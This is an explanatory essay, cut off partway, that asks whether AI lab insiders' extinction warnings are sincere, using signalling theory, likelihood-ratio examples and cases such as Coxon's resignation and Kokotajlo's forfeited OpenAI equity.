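# Costly personal acts by AI lab insiders as evidence that they believe AI is dangerous

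## The dispute over sincerity, and what a lab employee has to lose

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some insiders, meaning these companies' founders and current or former employees, have said for years that advanced AI has a serious chance of causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This view, the AI risk belief, is an odd one for the makers of a product to express, and outsiders disagree about whether the insiders mean it. Some insiders have also acted on the belief in ways that hurt their own interests, and people who defend their sincerity point to those acts.

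The dispute intensified in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that two colleagues who stayed at the company backed much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that concern rises with seniority. By then, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was preparing to do the same. Many readers took Hubinger's post for either a public-relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction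 debate breaks containment*.

### The charge of marketing

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues persuasively in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that AI companies' warnings about danger work as advertising, "intentional or not". He notes that AI is enormously expensive and its business model is still speculative, so the companies depend on investors and customers who think the technology extraordinary. A warning that AI could end civilisation implies that it is also capable of routine office work. Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, made a similar point in a discussion summarised in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). A grave risk warning would ordinarily lower a company's valuation, but Korosec suspects that investors in the present market may read danger as a sign of technical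 leadership and pay more for it.

Other critics think the warnings are meant to shape regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending an industry's rules to suit one's own company, and Sacks complained that Anthropic had stirred up state laws that hurt start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The writer Matt Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, also sees a bid to control regulation, which he thinks is a more immediate danger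 than AI itself. A third explanation is self-promotion, which fits individuals better than companies because a person who warns of the end of the world gets attention.

Together, these points rest only on the premise that insiders have reasons to issue such warnings whether or not they believe them, so no one has to be lying. If they do have such reasons, a listener learns very little about what the speaker thinks. This objection is more serious than an accusation of fraud, because evidence that a particular insider is honest and well-meaning does not answer it for the rest.

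The usual reply is that the views predate the business. Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, traces them to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent writer on AI who by 2008 was publishing papers on how superintelligent AI could destroy all human life. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, has no sympathy for the forecast but notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case at book length in 2014. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, says the executives themselves were issuing these warnings before they had an AI company to promote, and many of them before they had any job in the field.

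Alexander adds that people with no shares to promote also believe AI is dangerous. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

The age of these warnings rules out the idea that somebody invented them for a share sale in 2026. It is also good evidence of sincerity in a founder who was already giving them when they earned only ridicule. It is weaker evidence about an engineer who joined in 2025, when the belief was widespread and new staff had every reason to repeat it. An old idea can become useful later, so its age cannot show why a particular person voices it now. Even the early warnings had some commercial use. Richard Seymour points out in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales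 Pitch* (2026) that fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, so the warnings were already helping to justify a new organisation before it had a product.

The charge of regulatory capture also has a weakness. If Anthropic was using fear to win favour with government, the method was at least risky, because its warnings had made Sacks, a senior official, publicly hostile to the company.

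### Sincerity, strength and truth

Much of the argument goes wrong because people confuse three questions: whether speakers sincerely believe what they say, how strongly they believe it, and whether it is true.

Several of the harshest critics of the forecast accept that its proponents are sincere. Seymour thinks the extinction story is a fantasy that passes for criticism while feeding the hype, but does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Ball suspects that the technology companies have promoted a myth of their own genius so successfully that they now believe it. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, treats Coxon as a competent witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic commonly think, but rejects the prediction. Goedecke insists that the believers have earned the right to be taken as sincere, but finds their scenario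 a little too silly to believe. These positions are consistent, since an honest person can be mistaken and a cynic could repeat something true by accident.

It is hard to tell how strongly insiders hold this belief. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and someone who puts the chance at 1 percent can say that as truthfully as someone who puts it at 50. Numerical estimates help a little, but they can refer to different outcomes. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is for the death of all humans within ten years, whereas the 25 percent that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Axios in 2025 was for things going "really, really badly", which is a much broader category. In the discussion that 凤凰网 summarised, Anthony Ha, another TechCrunch editor, objected that Hubinger's estimate has no calculation behind it that anyone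 could check. Axios also notes that inside a lab a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone may sincerely hold such an estimate and still give it hardly any weight when deciding where to work.

Ordinary statements cannot settle whether an insider is sincere, because someone who doesn't hold the belief can say the same thing as someone who does and lose no more by it. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Adding more speakers does not help much. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Nolan. The letter is good evidence that the concern is respectable inside the companies, but employees risk little by signing a letter that expresses a respectable view.

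Hubinger's post is harder to judge. It might have embarrassed his employer just before a share sale, which would have made it risky to write. But Seymour thinks it was officially approved, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether an employee who makes such a remark is taking a risk or has permission.

Formal disclosures are no better as evidence of sincerity. A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus listing the risks to its business. *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic's offering warned investors about safety, but careful lawyers would include such a warning whether or not anyone at the company was worried about safety.

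This is why personal sacrifice attracts so much interest. Ha thought Coxon differed from the executives who talk constantly about AI risk, because Coxon had made a professional sacrifice for his judgment by leaving. Whether an insider has sacrificed anything, and how much, depends on how AI companies pay their staff.

### How the labs pay

Salary is the smaller part of what a lab employee has to lose. According to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026), many jobs at OpenAI start at over $200,000 a year, but the company's stock awards in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees, or about seven times a starting salary. Google's average before it went public in 2004 was about a sixth of OpenAI's, after adjusting for inflation. The OpenAI figure is a mean, so a few very large awards could have pulled it far above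 what a typical employee receives.

A company normally promises an employee a quantity of equity, meaning shares or share-like units, at the start, and the employee earns it in stages by staying. Equity already earned is vested, and an employee who leaves forfeits the unvested rest. Suppose a company promises a researcher shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years, and the researcher quits after eighteen months. The researcher keeps $1.5 million of shares and loses $2.5 million, along with future salary and any later grants.

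Employees who leave normally keep their vested shares because the shares are pay for work they have already done. The company can take them back only if the contract allows it.

A vesting cliff is the minimum time an employee must stay before any equity vests, usually twelve months. With a twelve-month cliff, the researcher with the $4 million grant would leave with no shares after eleven months, but with $1 million worth after one more. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was dropping the cliff altogether, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). The purpose was to let new employees take risks without fear of being dismissed before their first shares vested. As a result, someone who resigns early from OpenAI, for reasons of conscience or any other, now gives up less equity than before.

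While a company remains private, its employees usually have to wait to sell their shares until a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors buy shares from eligible staff. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months to start a data company. He kept about $700,000 of vested equity, a large part of his net worth, but told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he could not sell it until OpenAI had gone public and a further waiting period had passed. If OpenAI had required a year's service before any shares vested, he would have left with none. Ho did not leave over safety, but he did say publicly that he thinks the AI companies are overvalued, while holding stock that could lose value as a result.

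His position is also relevant to the charge that extinction warnings are marketing. Former employees often remain shareholders, so resigning does not by itself end their financial interest in the company's success. If the warnings raise valuations, an ex-employee with vested shares gains from them too.

The further waiting period that Ho mentioned is a lock-up, an agreement that stops existing shareholders from selling for a time after a company lists. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which cites the prospectus. On the first trading day, current and former employees and consultants, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares in total, worth about $26 billion at the offering price. Further blocks of roughly 300 to 350 million shares, not all of them held by staff,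 become sellable on 15 December 2026 and on three dates in January and February 2027. A much larger block can be sold after the annual results, and the rest over the following year.

The net loss from an act is what it takes from a person minus what it brings them in money, status, influence and inner satisfaction, so what employees forfeit on paper by leaving can overstate their loss. Rival labs are bidding hard for the same people, and a researcher who resigns and joins a competitor on similar terms within days may lose almost nothing.

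### What the shares are worth in December 2026

The value of the shares an employee gives up can change a great deal after the decision, which also makes the sacrifice harder to measure. In September 2026, the press expected Anthropic to list at close to $2 trillion. By 10 November, AI shares had fallen and investors were worried about spending, debt and regulation. The company was then aiming for at most $1.02 trillion, according to The Straits Times. Demand was stronger than this target suggested, and Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the expected range. *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026) put the valuation at $1.5 trillion. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

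The $1.5 trillion is hard to reconcile with the 13.4 billion outstanding shares that MarketWatch found in the prospectus, which would be worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 each. The price has since risen enough to make up the difference. The shares opened at $111.50 and fell to about $82 within days, but reached $118.86 on 3 December, for a market value of $1.57 trillion, according to the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026). On 4 December they hit a record $124.17 and then fell to $114.44 in early trading, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*.

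OpenAI is still private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called September an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026), and it now plans to list in the first half of that year. OpenAI is also trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had hoped.

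An employee who resigned in September thus made the decision under one set of prices, which have since changed. The expected cost of an act is what a person had reason to think it would cost when choosing it, and the realised cost is what it turned out to cost. Only the expected cost can be much evidence of the person's state of mind at the time, though newspapers usually report the realised cost.

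Insiders have put money, position or comfort at stake in four main ways:

- giving up equity, or knowingly risking it;
- resigning in public over safety;
- leaving to found a rival lab that promises to be more careful;
- changing their private plans to allow for a catastrophe.

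## How a costly act can reveal a belief

An insider can lose a great deal through any of these acts, but the size of the loss does not by itself show what the insider believes. People also give up money because they are tired, angry with a manager or hoping for something better. Economists have studied a similar problem with job applicants, who know things about themselves that an employer cannot check, and their answer applies to AI researchers with some changes. The sums and percentages in the examples below are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.

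### When talk alone is informative

Cheap talk can be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The company does not know, and it has one demanding job and one undemanding job. Suppose Sally would be bored in the undemanding job if her ability is high, and miserable in the demanding job if it is low. She then has every reason to tell the truth, and the company can believe her even though she gives up nothing by saying so. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor her work. Sally wants that job whatever her ability, so she will always say her ability is high, and the company learns nothing.

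Critics who call extinction warnings marketing are in effect putting insiders in Sally's second position. An engineer who confides the same worry to a spouse is much closer to the first position, because the engineer has little to gain from misleading the spouse.

Many speakers want to exaggerate, but only to a limited degree. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a listener can still learn from such a speaker which of a few ranges the truth lies in, but not exactly where. The closer the two parties' interests, the more the listener can learn.

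Suppose an insider's private estimate of the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100 percent, and the insider wants the public to believe a figure ten points higher. The insider cannot credibly report an exact number. If listeners took it at face value, the insider would add ten points, and if they subtracted ten, the insider would add twenty. But the insider can credibly say "the risk is low" for estimates below 30 percent and "the risk is high" for estimates above. Listeners who hear the first statement will guess 15 percent, the middle of its range, and those who hear the second will guess 65. An insider at exactly 30 wants the public to believe 40, which is equally far from both guesses, so no insider gains by switching statements. With a ten-point bias, some insiders would gain by misreporting if there were three or more such statements, and with a bias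 of 25 points or more, listeners can learn nothing even from two.

If insiders have even a moderate wish to alarm people, the exact numbers in their estimates carry very little information, and a figure such as Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is best read as a rough message that the risk is far from negligible.

Farrell and Rabin concede that it can always be rational to ignore all cheap talk, but they think sensible people instead start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. They also cite a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk did better than would be possible in theory for people who lie whenever it benefits them. They infer that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. An insider's word is therefore some evidence, though weak. It is weakest where the motive to exaggerate is strong, or where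 outsiders cannot tell how strong it is.

### Spence's condition

Actions can be convincing when words are not, under a condition that Michael Spence described for education. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), he imagined an employer who cannot tell two groups of applicants apart. Applicants in the first group are worth 1 to the employer, and those in the second are worth 2. Education does not make anyone more productive in this example, but it is harder for the less productive group. Each unit of education costs them 1 and costs the others a half, where cost includes effort and unpleasantness as well as money.

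Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive applicant who gets the education nets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get without it. A more productive applicant nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more. Only the productive applicants study, so the employer's rule is correct. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units would sort them equally well.

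The sorting works only because education costs one group more than the other. Spence pointed out that if it cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer could not use education to tell them apart.

Even a real sacrifice reveals nothing if everyone makes it. Suppose half the applicants come from each group, and the employer pays 1.5, their average worth, to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone with less. By studying, the less productive get 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 and the more productive get 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. Both amounts are more than the 1 they would get without studying, so everyone studies and the employer learns nothing about who is more productive. Something similar could happen at an AI lab if every departing safety researcher came under pressure to publish an anguished letter. The letters might take real effort to write and still not show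 which researchers were anguished.

Spence noticed another way signalling can fail. If applicants could get only one unit of education or three, one unit would be too small a burden to deter the less productive, while three would be a greater burden on the more productive than the higher wage was worth to them. Insiders face a similar gap. Signing an open letter takes almost no sacrifice, resigning can cost millions, and there are few options in between. A sincere employee may have no way to prove their belief without giving up too much.

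In Spence's job market model, employers eventually learn how good their new recruits are and correct any mistaken ideas about what education shows. Observers of AI labs can't directly check what a former researcher believed, so they can go on giving resignations too much or too little weight indefinitely.

An act can reveal a belief even when the person isn't trying to send a message. Spence noted that applicants may invest in education simply because it pays, without thinking of it as a signal. Similarly, a researcher who quits quietly because the work has become unbearable reveals something to anyone who learns of it, perhaps more than one who calls a journalist first.

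### The price of faking

A bigger sacrifice is not necessarily stronger evidence of a belief. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out the stable outcomes of a broad class of signalling games. They found honest signals that place no burden on the sender, and others that benefit the sender even before anyone responds. The trade-off that a dishonest sender would face keeps these signals honest, regardless of any burden that honest senders actually bear. This refuted, as a general rule, Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, a long-held view in biology that a signal such as a peacock's tail can be honest only because it is a burden.

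Their models are about animals, but the same logic applies to people. When a researcher resigns, it would be more useful to ask how much a colleague without the belief would have lost, on balance, by doing the same. Newspapers usually ask how much the researcher lost. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) say in *Undermining Mental Proof* that an act is credible evidence about a mind only if faking it would leave a person worse off on balance.

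Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe two ways of meeting the requirement. In Spence's example, everyone gets the same reward, but the groups differ in what they give up to get it. In the second way, everyone gives up the same thing but they differ in what they gain. A protest resignation mostly works in this second way. Two researchers with identical contracts forfeit identical shares when they resign, but only the one who believes the technology might kill people gains the relief of no longer building it.

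The anthropologist Joseph Henrich reached a related idea in 2009 while studying how beliefs spread. People learn much of what they know from others, so they can be misled by anyone who professes a belief without holding it. Henrich argued that learners protect themselves by looking for credibility enhancing displays, which are acts that would be strange for someone who did not hold the professed belief. Somebody who calls a mushroom safe and then eats it is more convincing than somebody who only calls it safe. A speaker who believes the mushroom is safe gives up nothing by eating it, whereas one who thinks it is poisonous would expect to be harmed.

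Henrich's theory is about what persuades people, and a costly act can persuade them of more than it supports. He applied the theory to religion, where fasting, celibacy and martyrdom help to win converts. Martyrs' deaths are excellent evidence that they sincerely believed, but martyrs have died for religions that contradict one another, so at least some of their beliefs were false.

### An invented resignation

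Suppose a researcher would forfeit $2.0 million by leaving a lab over safety and would gain $0.5 million in outside rewards, such as a new salary or public admiration. If the researcher believes AI is dangerous, they would also pay up to $3 million for the peace of mind of no longer contributing to it. Without that belief, the relief would be worth nothing to them.

The believer gains 0.5 + 3 − 2 = $1.5 million by leaving and so resigns, while the non-believer would lose $1.5 million and so stays. An observer who knew these figures could infer from a resignation that the person held the belief.

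If the outside rewards rise to $2.5 million, the non-believer gains $0.5 million by leaving, so both researchers resign. A newspaper could still truthfully report that each gave up $2 million in shares, but resigning would no longer show which of them believes AI is dangerous. A resignation can also be too expensive to be informative. If leaving cost $4 million and brought in only $0.5 million, even the believer would be $0.5 million worse off by going, and both researchers would stay.

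| Cost of leaving | Outside rewards | Believer's net gain | Non-believer's net gain | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.0m | $0.5m | $1.5m | −$1.5m | Believer only |
| $2.0m | $2.5m | $3.5m | $0.5m | Both |
| $4.0m | $0.5m | −$0.5m | −$3.5m | Neither |

In general, leaving shows which of the two researchers holds the belief when its cost exceeds the outside rewards, but by less than the value the belief adds to leaving, which is $3 million in this example. The cost and rewards are the amounts the researchers expect, not the amounts that result.

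Rewards therefore matter as much as losses, and they need not be financial. Spence counted status among the returns to education. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* says that people signal less when they gain less from making a good impression. By the same reasoning, the more the public admires people who resign over safety, the more resignations it should expect from people who mainly want admiration.

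The invented case also shows that an act reveals little about the strength of a belief. Suppose the value the researcher places on leaving rises in proportion to their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, from $0 at 0 percent to $6 million at 100 percent. With a cost of $2.0 million and rewards of $0.5 million, the researcher leaves at any estimate above 25 percent. A colleague with stronger scruples, facing the same cost and rewards, might value leaving at $12 million if catastrophe were certain, and would leave at any estimate above 12.5 percent. An observer who sees both leave cannot tell whether either has a high estimate or a lower one combined with strong scruples.

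### From choices to probabilities

Real employees do not divide so neatly. Many believers stay, for all sorts of reasons, and some non-believers resign in protest over other things. An observer can only ask how much more often believers do it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the act if the person holds the belief, divided by its probability if the person does not. It tells the observer how far to move:

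odds after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio

Suppose the labs employ 1,000 people who believe AI is dangerous and 1,000 who don't. An observer who knows nothing else about an employee should put the chance that they hold the belief at 50 percent. Over some period, 2 percent of the believers and 0.5 percent of the non-believers resign in protest, or 20 believers and 5 non-believers. Believers are four times as likely to resign in protest (a likelihood ratio of 4), and the chance that any one of the 25 who resigned holds the belief is 20 in 25, or 80 percent.

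If public admiration and job offers lead more non-believers to resign, so that 1.5 percent of them do, the people who leave will include 15 non-believers and the same 20 believers as before. The ratio drops to 1.33, and the chance that someone who resigned is a believer drops to 57 percent, barely higher than it would be if we didn't know they had resigned.

That calculation is somewhat unfair to people who resign, because it assumes that rewards attract only non-believers. A good job offer might also persuade a hesitant believer to leave. If the rewards added one percentage point to both groups, 3 percent of believers and 1.5 percent of non-believers would leave, and the chance that someone who left was a believer would be 67 percent. Rewards that attract both groups equally still weaken the evidence, but by less than rewards that attract only non-believers.

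The conclusion also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Suppose a resignation has a likelihood ratio of 4. A sceptic who started out thinking that only 10 percent of insiders really held the belief should move to 31 percent for the person who resigned, and a more trusting observer who started at 80 percent should move to 94. The two can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether the person is sincere, which may explain why arguments about individual cases rarely settle anything.

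Staying is far less informative than leaving. In the first version of the example, 980 believers and 995 non-believers stay, so the chance that a randomly chosen person who stayed is a believer is 980 in 1,975, or 49.6 percent, compared with 50 percent before. If these figures are anywhere near right, the common taunt that insiders who truly feared extinction would quit is almost no evidence against any one person who stays. It would be much stronger evidence if most believers resigned. If 60 percent of believers left, and still only 0.5 percent of non-believers, the chance that a person who stayed held the belief would fall to 29 percent. People who use the taunt are assuming that most believers would resign, and they seldom defend that assumption.

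Someone who believes AI is dangerous may still have ordinary reasons to stay at a lab. One is the hope that others will act instead. In Lohmann's 1993 paper *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, some people who could usefully join a costly protest abstain for this reason.

### Which belief the act reveals

A protest resignation may express at least two beliefs besides the belief that AI is dangerous: that the employer is careless, and that speaking out will help. Spence observed that education can be an informative signal for one kind of job and useless for another, because what makes studying easier need not make someone better at every kind of work. Similarly, a resignation can be informative about one of these beliefs and not about another.

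A researcher who thinks AI is extremely dangerous has a reason to stay if they trust their employer to handle it better than its rivals would. Another may have no view about extinction but leave because they are appalled at how the company treats its users' privacy. A third may think AI is dangerous and the employer reckless, but see little point in giving up shares to criticize the company publicly because they expect the criticism to achieve nothing. Some people in that position would resign anyway, to stop taking part.

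These conditions can explain why so few believers might resign. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 believers think their own employer is careless. Of those, 40 expect speaking out to help, and half of them can afford to resign. That leaves 20, the 2 percent in the earlier example, even though all 1,000 are sincere.

If the 5 non-believers who resigned also had genuine complaints about the company, then all 25 people who left were unhappy with it, and 20 of them believed AI was dangerous. An observer could be nearly certain that any one of them had a complaint, but only 80 percent sure that the person held that belief. Commentators tend to report such a resignation mainly as a warning about the fate of humanity and treat company politics as secondary.

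The person's stated reason for leaving helps to identify the motive, but it is again cheap talk. Someone who has already decided to leave loses nothing more by giving a more admirable reason than the real one, such as fear for the human race instead of a quarrel over promotion. The explanation deserves more trust when it is specific enough for former colleagues to contradict, or when the person gave the same reason before leaving became a possibility.

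Whichever belief the act reveals, the likelihood ratio compares people who hold that belief with people who do not, rather than a world in which AI is dangerous with one in which it is safe. To treat a resignation as evidence that AI is dangerous, an observer also needs some reason to think that insiders hold the belief more often when it is true, for example because they have seen evidence that outsiders have not.

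### Several acts at once

When several insiders resign, their departures can all provide evidence about a shared hypothesis, such as that serious worry is widespread among a lab's researchers. But one researcher's departure does little to prove that another was sincere.

We can also assume a likelihood ratio of 4 for each act as evidence that worry is widespread at the lab. This is a new assumption because the ratio now compares a lab where worry is widespread with one where it is rare, rather than one person with another. If three researchers act independently, the ratios multiply to give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. An observer who started at even odds should then be 98.5 percent confident that worry is widespread.

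But suppose the second and third researchers left because the first did. The first resignation may have shown them that the press would be sympathetic, or that other employers would still hire them. They would have been fairly likely to leave even at a lab where worry was rare. If each of their resignations has a ratio of only 1.2, the combined ratio is 4 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 5.8 to 1, which raises confidence to 85 percent, from 80 percent after the first resignation alone.

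Theory gives figures similar to 1.2, so a ratio that low need not be an arbitrary penalty. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews models in which people choose one after another, each with some private information and a view of what earlier people did. In the simplest example, Ann chooses first and follows her own information. Bob makes the same choice if his information agrees with hers, and if it disagrees he is torn and tosses a coin. If Ann and Bob chose differently, their choices cancel out and Carol, who comes third, follows her own information. If they chose alike, she does best to copy them whatever her own information suggests. She is then in an information cascade, and later observers learn nothing new from her choice.

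If each person's private information is right 80 percent of the time, Ann's act has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Bob follows her with probability 0.9 if she is right (0.8 from agreeing information, plus half of the remaining 0.2) and with probability 0.6 if she is wrong (0.2 plus half of 0.8), so his act has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Carol's act has a ratio of 1, because she would have acted in either case. Multiplied together, the three ratios give 6 to 1, which is close to the 5.8 above and far below 64.

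Carol is sincere, though. The others' choices have persuaded her, and she now believes she is doing the right thing. But her act adds no independent information about whether the three of them are correct. Copying therefore weakens the argument from "many insiders resigned" to "AI is dangerous" more than it weakens the argument that the people who resigned were sincere. If someone instead resigns out of loyalty to a friend, or because resigning has become admired, their sincerity is also in doubt.

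Philosophers disagree about whether a copied opinion can add evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a guru whose followers accept whatever the guru believes. They would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, so having more of them adds no evidence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this argument relies on a false general principle, that opinions which are not independent add no evidence, and that Goldman's formal case for the principle rests on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman is plainly right about followers who would copy anything, but few people copy others so automatically when it means giving up millions of dollars. A researcher who hears a colleague's reasons, checks them against what the lab is doing and then resigns has been influenced, but the ratio stays above 1 because the researcher might well have stayed if the reasons had been bad.

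Even when people resign independently, counting only the resignations can mislead observers. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that individual proofs support a conclusion about a population when they come from a representative sample, and especially when coordination is unlikely. People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of a lab. In Lohmann's model, some protesters are extremists who would protest whatever they privately knew, to sway a political leader who is watching the size of the crowd. A large company will have a few employees like that whether or not the rest are worried.

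Employees who stay also provide evidence, and their tiny effects add up. Suppose that in a team of 100 either everyone holds the AI risk belief or nobody does, and that no one resigns in protest. With the earlier figures, each person who stays contributes a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.995, or about 0.985. Multiplying a hundred of these ratios gives 0.22, which lowers an observer's probability that the team holds the belief from 50 percent to 18 percent. This result holds only if the 2 percent figure is right and the hundred people decided separately. But they share an employer, a vesting schedule and an idea of what their colleagues would think of them, so the true effect is likely to be much smaller.

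## Giving up equity

People who defend the insiders' sincerity often cite three researchers who were willing to forgo equity. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed this would lose him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner the same year, and he says he turned down nearly $1 million in equity rather than sign. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, by his own account two months before he would have earned his first shares there. These sacrifices were very different, and Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity in the end.

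### OpenAI's exit terms

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which entitled the holder to a capped share of the company's profits and carried no vote. For many employees, these units were worth more than their salaries. The units vested in stages, but employees could sell them only at tender offers that OpenAI organised.

Under the papers that new employees signed, OpenAI would cancel the equity units, including vested ones, of anyone who left and did not sign a "general release" within sixty days. Few new employees thought much about this term. A general release is usually just an agreement to drop legal claims, but OpenAI's also included a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade former employees to criticise the company, and a confidentiality clause that covered the release itself, so people who signed could not tell others about the restriction.

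OpenAI also had leverage over former employees because it could exclude them from the tender offers at its discretion. They might then own units worth millions on paper and have no way to sell them.

The news site Vox reported these terms in May 2024, and OpenAI responded that it would not strip anyone of equity for refusing to sign. When Vox's reporter, Kelsey Piper, asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied only that the statement "reflects reality". Several former employees told Piper it would be a big change. On 18 May Altman wrote that "we have never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and that OpenAI would not do so to people who declined to sign. He admitted that the old exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it. He offered to fix the agreements of former employees who had signed.

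OpenAI and its former employees could both have been right. A company never has to carry out a threat if everyone gives in to it, so the absence of cancellations is poor evidence of what OpenAI would have done to someone who refused. Even a few refusals would not have settled the question. If three people had refused, and each had an independent 50% chance of losing their units, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance that all three kept them.

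### What Kokotajlo expected to lose

Kokotajlo told Vox that he had joined OpenAI hoping it would behave more responsibly as it got closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and quit. He then declined to take on any new obligations, which left him free to criticise the company. He still couldn't publish its secrets, because he was bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

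The 85 percent figure comes from a 2024 online comment by Kokotajlo. He wrote that it was unclear how to value the equity he had given up, but that it was probably "about 85% of my family's net worth at least". He confirmed to a reader that he was counting the equity as part of that net worth, so the family had about $15 of other wealth for every $85 he put at risk. Some readers assumed he meant unvested equity, which anyone who quits loses. They did not yet know that OpenAI's terms also applied to vested equity.

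The dollar value of Kokotajlo's equity is less precise. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, the host introduced him as having risked "millions of dollars in equity". Kokotajlo gave his own estimate as a share of his wealth, which is more useful here because losing $1 million matters much less to someone who has $20 million.

He reportedly kept the equity. The best first-hand support for this is Altman's statement, which covered people who had refused to sign, and the 80,000 Hours introduction also speaks only of "risking" the loss. His realised cost, as far as the vested units go, was therefore probably nothing. A critic might conclude that he made no sacrifice at all, but the evidence lies in the expected cost:

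expected cost = chance of cancellation × value of the equity

If he thought there was a 90 percent chance that OpenAI would cancel his equity, his expected loss from refusing the agreement was 76.5 percent of his family's wealth. At even odds it was 42.5 percent, and at one chance in ten it was 8.5 percent. If he had been certain that OpenAI was bluffing, he would have expected to lose nothing, and almost anyone with the same belief who disliked the agreement would have refused it.

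Kokotajlo does not seem to have thought OpenAI was bluffing. He wrote of "the equity I gave up", as if it had already gone. He also made little of the loss, adding that his family was doing fine and that nobody should worry about them. People can write comments they don't mean, but this one is hard to explain as an attempt to look heroic.

The simple formula leaves out two things, both of which raise his expected cost. One is the risk that OpenAI would exclude him from tender offers and so stop him selling his units. Suppose he thought there was an even chance that the units would be cancelled and, if they weren't, an even chance that he would be unable to sell them. He would then have had a one-in-four chance of turning them into money. If units he couldn't sell were worthless to him, the expected cost was three-quarters of 85 percent, or about 64 percent of the family's wealth.

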